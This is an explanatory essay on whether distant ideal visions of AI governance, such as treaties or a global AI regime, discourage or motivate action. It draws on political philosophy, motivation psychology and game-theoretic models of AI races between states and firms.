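# Whether Unattainable Ideal Visions Can Motivate Action in AI Governance

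## What is an ideal vision of AI governance, and why might it discourage people?

AI governance consists of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers the research and policy work that aims to improve them. Governments supply only part of it, such as laws and treaties. Companies' rules about when to release a model and unwritten norms among researchers also count.

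"Governance" has a descriptive sense and a normative one. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the field was taking shape, defined both in slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019). The descriptive sense covers the processes by which people make and implement decisions. The normative sense is a good set of such processes, usually one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, keeps both senses and adds safety to the list.

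Even a world with no laws on AI has AI governance in the descriptive sense. Whether it has AI governance in the normative sense depends on what good governance would look like. An ideal vision answers that question in full by describing how institutions or society ought to be. Its author doesn't need to show that it is likely to come about.

### AI ideal governance

Dafoe (2018) named the study of such visions "AI ideal governance" in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for what was then a very small field. He divided the field into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a new city. Researchers on the technical landscape study the materials, as an engineer would follow the price and strength of steel. Researchers on AI politics study the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may hurt one another in pursuing them. AI ideal governance corresponds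 to the master plan. Researchers in this cluster ask which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and they propose plans that these groups could agree on.

An ideal vision of AI governance describes what countries and companies would build together if they could cooperate well enough. To work this out, Dafoe asked which values people from different cultures share, which institutions could serve those values without sliding into tyranny, and who may decide what and by which voting rules. He gave two reasons for asking before anyone can build it. People who know what they want can steer events towards it, and an attractive shared plan makes cooperation easier in the meantime. He added that it may be possible to get commitments to share the wealth AI produces while nobody yet knows who will own it. Presumably such commitments become harder to get once people know.

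He described ideal governance as the least developed part of the agenda and of the field, and it does not seem to have become a large part of the field since. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later and much larger literature review, sorts research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that argues for particular policies. Ideal governance does not have its own heading. The closest topic, lessons from ethics and political theory, comes last in a list of perspectives on the problem. The review's definition of the field still leaves plenty of room for ideals, since it includes helping the world to "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future".

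Rory Gillis, who adopted Dafoe's term to defend it against sceptics, illustrates the approach with a private AI laboratory. A conventional analyst starts from the regulations and incentives the laboratory faces now, while a student of ideal governance asks what a laboratory committed to safety would write into its constitution and which values would guide it. The answer may be close to present practice or far from it, so Gillis denies that all ideal governance is utopian. He reserves "utopian" for blueprints of institutions in the far future.

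Sortition, or choosing the members of a body by lot, is a modest ideal. In one version, a country would draw 1,000 citizens at random, pay them to study the presidential candidates for several months, and let only them vote. The group would resemble the population, and its members would have good reason to think hard because each vote would count for so much. An AI company could fill an oversight board the same way. Sortition describes how an institution ought to be, but it doesn't require people to be better than they are. As Gillis notes, part of its appeal is that it makes up for people's imperfections.

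A world regime in control of AI development is a remote ideal. Dafoe listed four kinds of international body that might end a race between great powers. The weakest would set safety standards, and he thought it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger body would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency. A third, stronger still, would have the means to enforce cooperation itself. The strongest would be a global project that developed AI outside the control of the great powers and held a monopoly on a technology that their armed forces want. Dafoe asked how likely great powers were to give up so much. He wanted researchers to learn from past episodes, including the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Four years after listing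 these bodies, Dafoe called the building of strong global institutions for AI "a historically unparalleled challenge", though one that the world may have to meet.

Many proposals fall between a lottery for board seats and a world monopoly. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes several. One is multilateral treaties that bind the United States and China. Another is a credible promise by the United States to share the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do), so that other countries feel less need to race for it.

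### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have argued about such visions for much longer, mainly in terms set by John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In ideal theory, Rawls worked out principles for a just society by assuming that everyone complies with them and that the society is rich and developed enough to put them into practice. Non-ideal theory starts from actual injustice, partial compliance and present constraints. Rawls held that ideal theory had to come first, because people who set out to remedy injustice would otherwise lack an aim. Even in ideal theory, he took human nature as fixed, a restriction he later summed up in the phrase "realistic utopia".

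Since then philosophers have used the two labels for several different contrasts, and Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separates three.

In one sense, ideal theory assumes that everyone follows the rules, while non-ideal theory assumes that some people don't. In AI governance, an ideal theorist might ask which safety rules would be right for developers who all obey them, while a non-ideal theorist asks what a careful developer should do when competitors break the rules. Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all cases of partial compliance. For example, a rich woman in an unjust society may have to give more than her fair share to the poor, because other rich people give nothing and her money still helps. But a man who would be alone in protesting against an activist's unjust imprisonment may have no duty to protest, since he would make enemies without freeing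 anyone.

Utopian and realistic theories also differ on how far facts may limit principles. G. A. Cohen thought that justice itself does not depend on facts, which matter only when people decide what to do. Political realists think even Rawls set aside too many facts. They would begin with selfishness, corruptibility and existing power, and put peace and order ahead of perfect justice. The last contrast is between end-state theory, which describes the goal, and transitional theory, which looks for ways to improve society from its current state.

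A proposal can be ideal in one of these senses and non-ideal in another. The plan for a world regime on AI describes an end state, but its designers would want inspectors because they would expect states to cheat. So when a critic says an ideal is too far from reality, it is worth finding out which part of reality the ideal leaves out.

### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

The usual complaint about ideals is that they are unrealistic. In *Feasibility constraints for political theories*, Lawford-Smith (2010) asks what is central to this complaint and to the related complaints that ideals are "utopian" or "impractical". In ordinary use, "unrealistic" conflates at least four properties of a goal.

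A goal is impossible if nothing could count as reaching it, or if reaching it would break the laws of nature. For example, no treaty could give every country the single most powerful AI. Few serious ideals are impossible in this sense. Lawford-Smith (2011) observes that if "feasible" meant only conceptually or metaphysically possible, almost everything political philosophers propose would qualify, including the plans of anarchists and communists.

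A goal is infeasible if the people concerned could not achieve it even if they tried. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test of whether any hard constraint, such as a law of physics, rules the goal out. The second measures how likely someone who tried would be to succeed, given soft constraints such as poverty or custom. Feasibility therefore depends on who is trying. A small country without a chip industry cannot halt AI development worldwide, however hard it tries, but a halt may be feasible for the United States and China acting together.

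A feasible goal can still be improbable, meaning that it is unlikely to come about for whatever reason. Often the reason is that the people who could achieve it will not try. For example, a treaty that two governments could sign next month is feasible, but it is improbable if neither of them wants it.

Some philosophers think this account of feasibility counts too many goals as feasible. It assumes that people try, so it ignores whatever might keep them from trying, such as fear, distrust or a hostile domestic lobby. Discouragement can be one of these obstacles. Suppose people do not try because they expect to fail, and the goal is out of reach only because they do not try. Their low expectations are then part of what makes the goal improbable, and a critic who says the odds are low is partly describing the effect of discouragement.

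The remaining property is approachability, which means that people can make measurable progress towards a goal even if they can never fully reach it. An AI industry without accidents may never exist, but people can count the accidents and reduce them from year to year. Rawls allowed for this kind of progress. In a passage that Valentini quotes, he writes of a long-term goal that people might achieve or work towards, "usually in gradual steps". Other ideals, such as a world monopoly on AI development, are harder to approach gradually. If one great power stays outside, there is no monopoly and the race that it was meant to end may go on, so coming close to that ideal could bring much less than a proportionate share of its benefit.

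### Three jobs for an ideal

People use ideals to judge the present, set a direction and motivate one another to act, and the same vision can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Judging the present may even require a vision that nobody will carry out. Valentini discusses an example in which justice requires the wealthy to give 60 per cent of their income to the poor, but few would do so. A theorist who treats their selfishness as fixed might recommend 1 per cent, which is more likely to take effect. But a society that measured itself against the 1 per cent would not notice how unjust it was. The theorist should therefore leave people's misconduct out of the assumptions when setting a standard for judging society, but include it when recommending something people will follow. Valentini concludes that the right degree of idealisation depends on the question a theory has to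 answer. It follows that "people will never do this" is a weak criticism of an ideal meant only to measure how far AI companies or governments fall short.

Philosophers disagree about whether setting a direction requires an ideal. Amartya Sen argues that it does not, because people can tell that a society with racial discrimination is less just than the same society without it, even if they have no picture of perfect justice. Similarly, they can compare two mountains without knowing the height of the tallest on Earth. A. John Simmons replies that such comparisons are of little help to climbers trying to reach the highest peak. They need to know which peak that is, because the taller of two nearby hills may not be on the way to it. Both points seem right, but they apply to different decisions in AI policy. An official choosing between a lax inspection scheme and a strict one does not need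 a vision of the ideal. Such a vision is more useful when the choice is between a national scheme and a weaker international one, and the national scheme might obstruct later agreement.

Dafoe hoped for direction of this second kind. He wrote that a model of AI governance could be a beacon that leads the world out of rivalry, if the model was appealing, realistic, self-enforcing and robust. The remaining problem would then be how to order the steps toward it.

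Dafoe also includes a short section on motivation, on the last page before the appendix. He doubts that design work will produce a simple solution soon, and calls for a simple and compelling vision of the benefits of cooperation to help motivate it. His argument is much simpler than a constitution for a world regime. Safe development of AI would bring such vast benefits, and unsafe development such vast harm, that it is foolish to squabble over shares if doing so makes safety less likely.

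The motivational objection to ideal visions of AI governance is that a vision people see as unreachable fails to move them to act, or discourages them. If it merely fails to move them, its author has wasted some effort but can still use the vision as a standard for comparison. Publishing it does harm if it discourages people who would otherwise have worked for something less ambitious. Because the objection concerns what people believe is reachable, a feasible treaty can discourage people who think it is impossible, and an infeasible one can inspire people as long as they don't know it is infeasible.

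### Why an ideal might put people off

Gillis gives three reasons to take seriously the objection that ideal visions discourage people. The first is the distance between the ideal and the present. Readers who get a vague blueprint and no roadmap may lament the state of the world and do nothing more. A utopia also draws attention to that distance, which makes the task look bigger. Gillis replies that work on ideals can help supply the roadmap, and that it is uncharitable to demand a full policy programme from every theorist when others could do that part.

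Ideals can also look strange, and people turn away from what they cannot relate to. One reader argued to Gillis that a world with advanced AI might differ from ours as much as ours differs from medieval Europe, so almost any detailed account of its institutions will sound weird, which may hurt a young field that needs respectability. Gillis granted that weird theories may well be ineffective and that he had not taken the problem seriously enough, but he had no further answer.

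His last reason is that other messages may work better. A warning that inaction could lead to human extinction appeals to self-interest and requires little agreement about values, since nearly everyone thinks extinction is bad. Gillis answers that different things inspire different people, so some will respond more to a hopeful ideal than to talk of catastrophe alone.

Even an attainable ideal can seem strange or motivate people less than warnings do. For example, a company could choose its oversight board by lot within the year, but its staff might still find the idea odd and less motivating than a warning. Only the objection about the gap between the ideal and the present depends on how far away the ideal is. Evidence that people find a vision weird, or that fear moves them more, therefore doesn't yet show that they lose heart because they think it is out of reach.

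## How could thinking a goal unreachable stop people from working for it?

Psychologists usually use expectancy-value theory to explain why people put less effort into goals they don't expect to reach. John Atkinson developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why people strive for achievement, and Jacquelynne Eccles later extended it to education. In its simplest form, a person's motivation to pursue a goal equals their estimated chance of success multiplied by the value they place on it. Because the theory multiplies the two, motivation is zero if either is zero. A pupil who is certain she will fail mathematics therefore won't study, however much she would like to pass.

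Someone may read a plan for a world regime on AI and like it, but put its chance of success near zero. The value they place on the plan, multiplied by that chance, is then near zero too, so they do something else. Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy likewise traces motivation largely to what people believe they can do rather than to their objective circumstances. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* builds an account of collective action on this theory.

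However, a tiny chance of reaching a very valuable goal can have a higher expected value than a good chance of reaching a modest one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of something worth 100,000 has an expected value of 100, while an even chance of something worth 100 has an expected value of 50. So the theory predicts discouragement about a very valuable ideal only if people treat small chances as zero or don't feel a goal's value in proportion to its size. Both seem likely, but they are additional assumptions that experiments on very hard goals could test.

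### The difference that effort makes

Chance times value measures how good a prospect is. It doesn't show whether to work for it. People value tomorrow's sunrise and are certain of it, yet nobody works to bring it about. Someone deciding whether to act needs to know how much better things would go with the effort than without it, less what the effort costs:

*net benefit = (rise in the chance of full success × value of full success) + partial gains − cost*

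In an invented example, an ideal treaty on AI is worth 100 and has a 2% chance of adoption, while a modest national rule is worth 10 and has a 60% chance. A campaign for either costs 2. The treaty campaign would raise the treaty's chance by half a percentage point and also bring partial gains worth 3, such as inspection methods that governments could use without a treaty. The campaign for the modest rule would raise its chance by ten percentage points.

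| | Treaty, with partial gains | Treaty, all or nothing | Modest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance × value before the campaign | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rise in chance × value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partial gains | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Net benefit of the campaign | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Multiplying the chance of success by the value gives 6 for the modest rule and 2 for the treaty, but only the treaty campaign with partial gains is worth running. The starting chances of 2% and 60% do not affect which campaign is worth running.

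The treaty campaign comes out ahead only because of the partial gains. Without them it loses 1.5, which is worse than the modest campaign, and it would have to double the treaty's chance to 4% to break even. On these figures, someone who sees the treaty as all or nothing would be right not to campaign for it. To answer that person, an advocate has to show what the campaign would achieve if the treaty failed, because praising the treaty won't address the objection. If a partly completed treaty would do harm, the partial gains become a loss.

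The chance of success is still useful evidence of how much difference effort would make. If a treaty has a 2% chance because two governments oppose it for reasons no campaign can change, more effort will probably add nothing. If it has a 2% chance because hardly anyone has tried, early efforts could add a lot. And if a rule has a 60% chance because a large coalition is already pushing for it, one more supporter might hardly matter. Whether to work for an unlikely goal should therefore depend on why it is unlikely.

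Psychologists have made some of the same corrections to the simple theory. Eccles added cost, which includes money, time and stress. *International Students' Motivation to Study Abroad* lists a further component, the loss of valued alternatives. In the treaty example, even the better version of the campaign has a net benefit of only 1.5, so a campaigner who had to give up other work with a net benefit of 2 should not run it.

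Evidence also suggests that people respond to how much their effort matters, separately from the size of the reward. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied how hard people concentrate when a reward depends partly on things they can't control. Participants put in more mental effort when the reward was larger and when their effort made more difference to whether they got it. These two factors had separate effects on their brain activity. A laboratory task differs greatly from a political campaign, where the reward is remote and nobody tells people how much their effort counts, but the result supports distinguishing the value of a goal from the difference effort makes to reaching it.

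One citizen's effort makes almost no difference to whether an AI treaty passes, and if people counted only their own contribution, hardly anyone would campaign for anything. Researchers on protest find that people also care about what the group can do. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of this research, separates group efficacy, the belief that people can solve a shared problem together, from political efficacy, the belief that political action can affect what government does. A supporter of an AI treaty might lose heart because she thinks its supporters will never unite, or because she thinks no government would listen if they did. A large petition might reassure her about the supporters but not about the government.

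Some evidence suggests that people's willingness to act depends more on belief in the group than on belief in their own contribution. In one study in *From imagination to activism*, people who became better able to imagine a different society also became more willing to take part in collective action. Their growing belief in what the movement could achieve accounted for part of this link, but belief in the importance of their own contribution accounted for none. The pattern appeared between the first two measurements but not at a later follow-up, so it may not last.

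### When the goal depends on what others do

Low expectations can do damage in a second way when a goal is collective. Someone who works alone and expects to fail may give up on something she could have achieved, but her doubts don't change what anyone else does. In a race to build AI, each developer's doubts about the others can change the outcome for all of them.

Game theorists study this with small tables of payoffs. In the table below, two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each number is what a developer gets, given what its rival does. The figures are again invented.

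| Developer's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the assurance game, a player that races gets 3 whatever its rival does. A player that shows restraint gets 4 if the rival does too, and nothing otherwise. If *q* is the chance that the rival will show restraint, restraint yields 4*q* on average, which is at least as good as racing only when *q* is 75% or more. The game is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt. The second name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

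Suppose both developers think there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back. That is fairly optimistic, but it is below 75%, so both race. Each then sees the other racing and lowers its estimate, and observers wrongly conclude that restraint was never possible. Both developers could have held back, and both would then have gained and had no reason to break away. In the terms used earlier, mutual restraint was feasible, but pessimism made it improbable.

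Such pessimism is hard to escape because what each developer expects depends on what it thinks the other expects. A developer that trusts its rival's intentions may still race if it thinks the rival doesn't trust it. Commentators who keep saying that a pause will never happen may therefore help prevent one, even if each developer privately disagrees.

The threshold also complicates the treaty example, which assumed that effort raises the chance of success smoothly. Raising both developers' estimates from 20% to 40% doesn't change what either does, but raising them from 70% to 76% leads both to switch to restraint. A campaign for restraint could therefore look useless for years while bringing the developers closer to switching. It could also stop well short of the threshold and achieve nothing, and outsiders may not be able to tell which is happening.

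The prisoner's dilemma differs from this assurance game in one number. A developer that races while its rival holds back now gets 5, perhaps because it captures the whole market, instead of the 4 it would get by holding back too. If the rival races, racing still gets the developer 3 instead of 0. Both developers therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Trust doesn't help, since a developer certain that its rival will hold back still gets 1 more by racing. Anyone who wants restraint has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives nuclear weapons as an example that fits. If building them costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed opponent, each country does better by building, but both end up in a standoff, 1 worse off than if neither had built.

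### Which game are AI developers and states playing?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, built one model that can produce either game (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In it, two countries each develop AGI either at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to get there receives the larger prize, but if either country accelerates, both face a possible catastrophe.

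To put numbers on their model, suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, which is 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected cost of catastrophe is 1, and in an assurance game if it is 3. Caution is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is cautious is at least the gain from accelerating divided by the expected cost of catastrophe. With a cost of 3, that chance must be at least two thirds. With a cost of 1, it would have to be at least 2, which is impossible, so no amount of trust in the rival makes caution worthwhile.

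Whether trust can help therefore depends on how bad the countries think a catastrophe would be, compared with the advantage of being first. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that trusts its rival more will still race. But if both countries become more afraid of AI, they may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the racers' own assumptions that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) must be an assurance game. People who want the United States to race think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed this might attack before the project was finished. The country that built so powerful a system would also be in danger if it lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overturn that country's democracy.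 A state that understood these dangers would race only if it expected others to.

In one illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival will cooperate is more than one in nine, or about 11%, so only extreme pessimism would prevent it. In another example, much less pessimism is enough. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Both examples are assurance games, so we can learn little from that label alone about how much pessimism matters.

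Other papers give the shared danger less weight or leave it out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that states care more about relative capability than absolute safety, because a rival's superiority is an immediate threat and misaligned AI is a future one. In its formula, a state's security is its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so pausing can never make a state more secure, whatever its rival does. This conclusion follows if governments do think this way, which the formula assumes. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a model of the United States and China also begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation yields the most growth.

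*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that the usual case for racing has this structure but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing raises several risks, that its advantages may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), instead infer a stag hunt from the gains that countries could make by cooperating on policy, governance and trade. Large joint gains aren't enough to show this, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also do better by both cooperating than by both defecting. They would need to show that a country would not prefer to race while its rival held back.

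The payoff for restraint could also be so low that there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which, before accounting for risk, two unsafe developers get 2 each per round and two safe ones get 1 each. Mutual safety is the better outcome over the whole game only when the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13%. Below that level, mutual restraint would leave both players worse off, so it is not an ideal they are failing to reach.

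Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map the whole range for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

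- If losing control costs less than about 0.76 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between about 0.76 and 2.2 times, they are in an assurance game, and trust decides the outcome.
- Above about 2.2 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

Pessimism about the rival therefore matters only in the middle range, because below it the states won't pause even if they trust each other, and above it they can pause without trust. When the states aren't evenly matched, the leader may pause while the one behind races to catch up.

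Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, as experts, governments and the public take the danger more seriously. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and much of its evidence about perceptions dates from 2023 and 2024. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their formulas are more useful than the trend they report, because a reader who doubts that the room is growing can still use them to see what would have to change for it to grow.

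Companies may be easier to model than states, because they care mainly about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race, and if it is high, they can keep pace with safety research and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the two, both racing and pacing are stable. In one example from this middle range, each firm earns 0.40 times its initial rate of profit if both pace, and about 0.34 times if both race. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows down and its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the firm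 race if it expects its rival never to slow down.

Market conditions can make this worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. That looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, and the proposed remedies include mergers, resource limits and ways for firms to commit themselves, all of which change incentives.

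Different activities may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This distinction seems a sensible starting point for thinking about ideals too. A laboratory willing to publish its safety tests if others did might still refuse to slow down under any circumstances.

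In a capability race, the game that leaders are playing probably depends on how much danger they see, and their public statements don't show which game it is. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when some AI executives were calling for a slower pace, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, since it puts the value in winning. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, which a player in either game could say. To tell which game he is playing, we would need to know what he would want if he were certain that China would stop too.

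If the great powers are in an assurance game, it is a pessimistic one. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. If Chinese officials agree, an American appeal for restraint could make them think the United States is less likely to restrain itself.

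Inspection could raise that estimate without requiring either side to take the other's word. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs inspection even when both countries fear a catastrophe more than they want to be first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide new capabilities until release, pacing in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. How good the inspection must be depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use for their trust dilemma, a state needs to be only 11% sure of its rival, so rough checks would be enough. In their example of the United States and China, a state needs to be 90% sure, and inspectors who miss one violation in five may not be enough.

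## Is an ideal mistaken if people will never be moved to carry it out?

Suppose a theorist argues that the United States and China ought to put advanced AI under joint control, and a critic answers that they never will. The critic may mean only that the argument is useless, or he may also mean that it is false, because governments can't have a duty to do something they will never be moved to do. The motivational objection is about usefulness, while philosophers who debate unrealistic ideals have mostly argued about truth. The two complaints are easy to confuse, and someone who thinks an ideal is false has little reason to ask whether it discourages people.

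David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, defends theories of justice against the objection that people will never do what they require, both in *Utopophobia* (2014) and in a longer 2020 book of the same name. He answers, "I never said they would." Estlund finds the distinction between truth and usefulness even in Machiavelli, who warned that a man who attends to what people ought to do, and neglects what they do, will ruin himself. Machiavelli's reason was that people live very differently from how they ought to, so he too thought there was a truth about how they ought to live.

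### Why "won't" is not "can't"

Estlund's opponents often rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do. He grants it for the sake of argument and tries to show that it doesn't help them. His reasoning in these two works, and in his earlier article *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, runs roughly as follows:

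1. People have no duty to do what they are unable to do.
2. Someone is able to do something if she would be likely enough to succeed if she set out to do it and didn't give up.
3. An act that passes this test can still be very unlikely, because the person has no wish to do it. So being unlikely to do something is not the same as being unable to do it.
4. Someone may even be unable to bring herself to try, or to keep trying. By step 2, she is still able to do the thing itself.
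5. So the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not release people from duties that they won't carry out, or can't bring themselves to carry out.
6. Nor does unwillingness release them in some other way, or selfish people could escape their duties by being selfish.
7. Justice is a moral requirement on a society. So a theory of justice is not false merely because people will never live up to it.

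Step 2 is much the same test that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use for feasibility, so Estlund is defending ideals that are feasible but improbable.

To illustrate step 3, Estlund says the chance that he will dance like a chicken during a lecture is very close to zero. Nothing stops him, though, and becoming even less likely to do it would not make the dance any harder. It is unlikely only because he doesn't want to do it, so it would be wrong to call it "nearly impossible".

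Estlund's 2020 book uses the example of Messy Bill for steps 4 and 6. Bill dumps his rubbish instead of taking it to the curb, and says he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and he could easily take the rubbish out if he tried. Estlund thinks it would be silly to release Bill from the duty because of his selfishness, which seems right.

The example works partly because it leaves out phobias. A man with a severe phobia might also succeed if he tried, so step 2 counts him as able, yet most people would excuse him. Estlund can accept this, because he claims only that a lack of motivation is not an excuse in itself. The selfishness that critics usually cite against ideals also looks more like Bill's than like a phobia. Governments that race to build AI because they fear a rival are a harder case, since the danger may be real. Estlund grants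 that a theory is false if it demands more sacrifice than people have a duty to make, and he calls such theories harsh. A theory that required one state to disarm while its rival armed might be harsh in this sense. But a demand can be unlikely to be met without being harsh. Probably nobody avoids every unjustified lie, but we don't drop the rule against lying for that reason.

Estlund thinks the same reasoning applies to a whole society as to Bill, even though nobody can make everyone else behave, because requiring people to behave is different from requiring someone to make them behave. Suppose a school requires a teenager to arrive on time, and his parents know that he will preen in front of the mirror and be late whatever they do. The school made its demand of the boy, not his parents, and he could easily meet it. Likewise, every official could stop giving jobs to relatives, even though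 nobody could get them all to stop.

Most people who read about an ideal for AI are in the parents' position. They can't get governments or companies to comply, and any duty to comply falls on those governments and companies together. A campaigner can therefore accept Estlund's argument and still not know whether there is anything she should do.

Members of a group don't always have a duty to act alone, either. In an example from the 2020 book, a patient needs one doctor to cut and another to stitch. If the second doctor has gone to play golf, the first shouldn't cut, because the patient would die in agony. On Estlund's analysis, which the philosopher Nicholas Southwood sets out in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, it ought to be the case that both doctors act, and each has a duty to act if the other does. Two AI developers in an assurance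 game are in a similar position. They ought to hold back together, but a developer whose rival is certain to race may have no duty to hold back.

### Standards and practical goals

Estlund agrees with his critics that likelihood matters when people choose a practical goal. Pursuing a standard that people are too unlikely to meet can be wasteful or disastrous, and he is willing to call that utopian. But he denies that a standard of justice has to be a sensible goal.

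He borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a manuscript, and he has a duty to do so. He knows that if he accepts, he will put the work off and finish it very late, if at all. He should decline, because accepting would hold other people up. Yet he also ought to accept and write the review, and he does wrong by not doing both. Similarly, a society can have a duty to build an institution and comply with it, but if people won't comply, it may be wrong to build the institution.

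Two trustworthy states might need only a short AI treaty without inspectors. If one would cheat, the treaty could be worse than none, because it would leave the honest state exposed. That is a good reason not to sign, but the two states may still have a duty to both sign the treaty and keep it.

When one part of an ideal is missing, adding the other parts can make things worse, which economists call the problem of second best. Estlund's example is compensation for victims of injustice. Impartial people might be better off without some forms of compensation, because they encourage people to think like victims. Among people as they are, doing without those forms might be a disaster. So although Estlund defends distant ideals as true, he warns against carrying them out piece by piece.

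He uses "aspirational" for theory that makes no allowance for people's failings and "concessive" for theory about what to do given those failings. Most theories mix the two. For example, a theorist may concede that there will be crime and ask how prison guards ought to behave, then concede that the guards will fall short and ask what to do about that. A theorist who conceded everything people will do would have nothing left to recommend. Critics who call an ideal unrealistic therefore hold some unrealistic standards themselves, unless they think everything is already as it should be.

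Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, argues that accepting all this but reserving the word "justice" for the concessive part has an odd result. A country might be so full of vicious racists that the best institutions it can have are ones that accommodate them. If justice meant only doing one's best given how others will behave, those institutions would be just.

### The realist reply

Political realists can grant that Bill ought to take out his rubbish and still object to Estlund's way of doing political philosophy. Galston (2010), in *Realism in political theory*, lists several features of realism, including attention to passions and emotions, a robust sense of what is politically possible, and a rejection of utopian thinking. Jubb, in *Political Realism*, reports Alison McQueen's view that realists share a commitment to the ideas that politics is a distinct kind of activity, that it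 involves conflict, that order is fragile, and that philosophers must take the constraints on political action seriously.

Bernard Williams, whom Galston counts among the realists, thought the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. Until people have some answer, they can't settle or even raise other political questions.

The realist case is strongest when it starts from why people need politics. People disagree about what is right, and they don't reliably do even what they think is right. Rawls treats disobedience as an exception, but realists treat it as normal. On their view, a theory of government for people who always comply is like a theory of medicine for people who never fall ill. Political theory is also meant to guide action, so a theory that gives real people no guidance fails, even if everything in it is true. Galston writes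 that realists regard the longing for "a world beyond politics" as a distraction at best and destructive at worst.

Estlund answers the charge that his principles are meant for other, better people. He says that justice requires actual people to be better, not just that it would require certain things if they were. Similarly, someone who has saved too little for retirement ought to have saved from the beginning, even though she should now save more than she would otherwise have needed to.

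One complaint is that morally perfect people might not need police or courts, so a theory about them isn't about politics. Estlund replies, "Fine, let it not count as a political philosophy." It could still be the right account of justice. He doubts that such an account would be useless, but he denies that it has to be useful. Pure mathematicians often don't care whether their work has uses, and few people think the greatest theorems are worthless for that reason.

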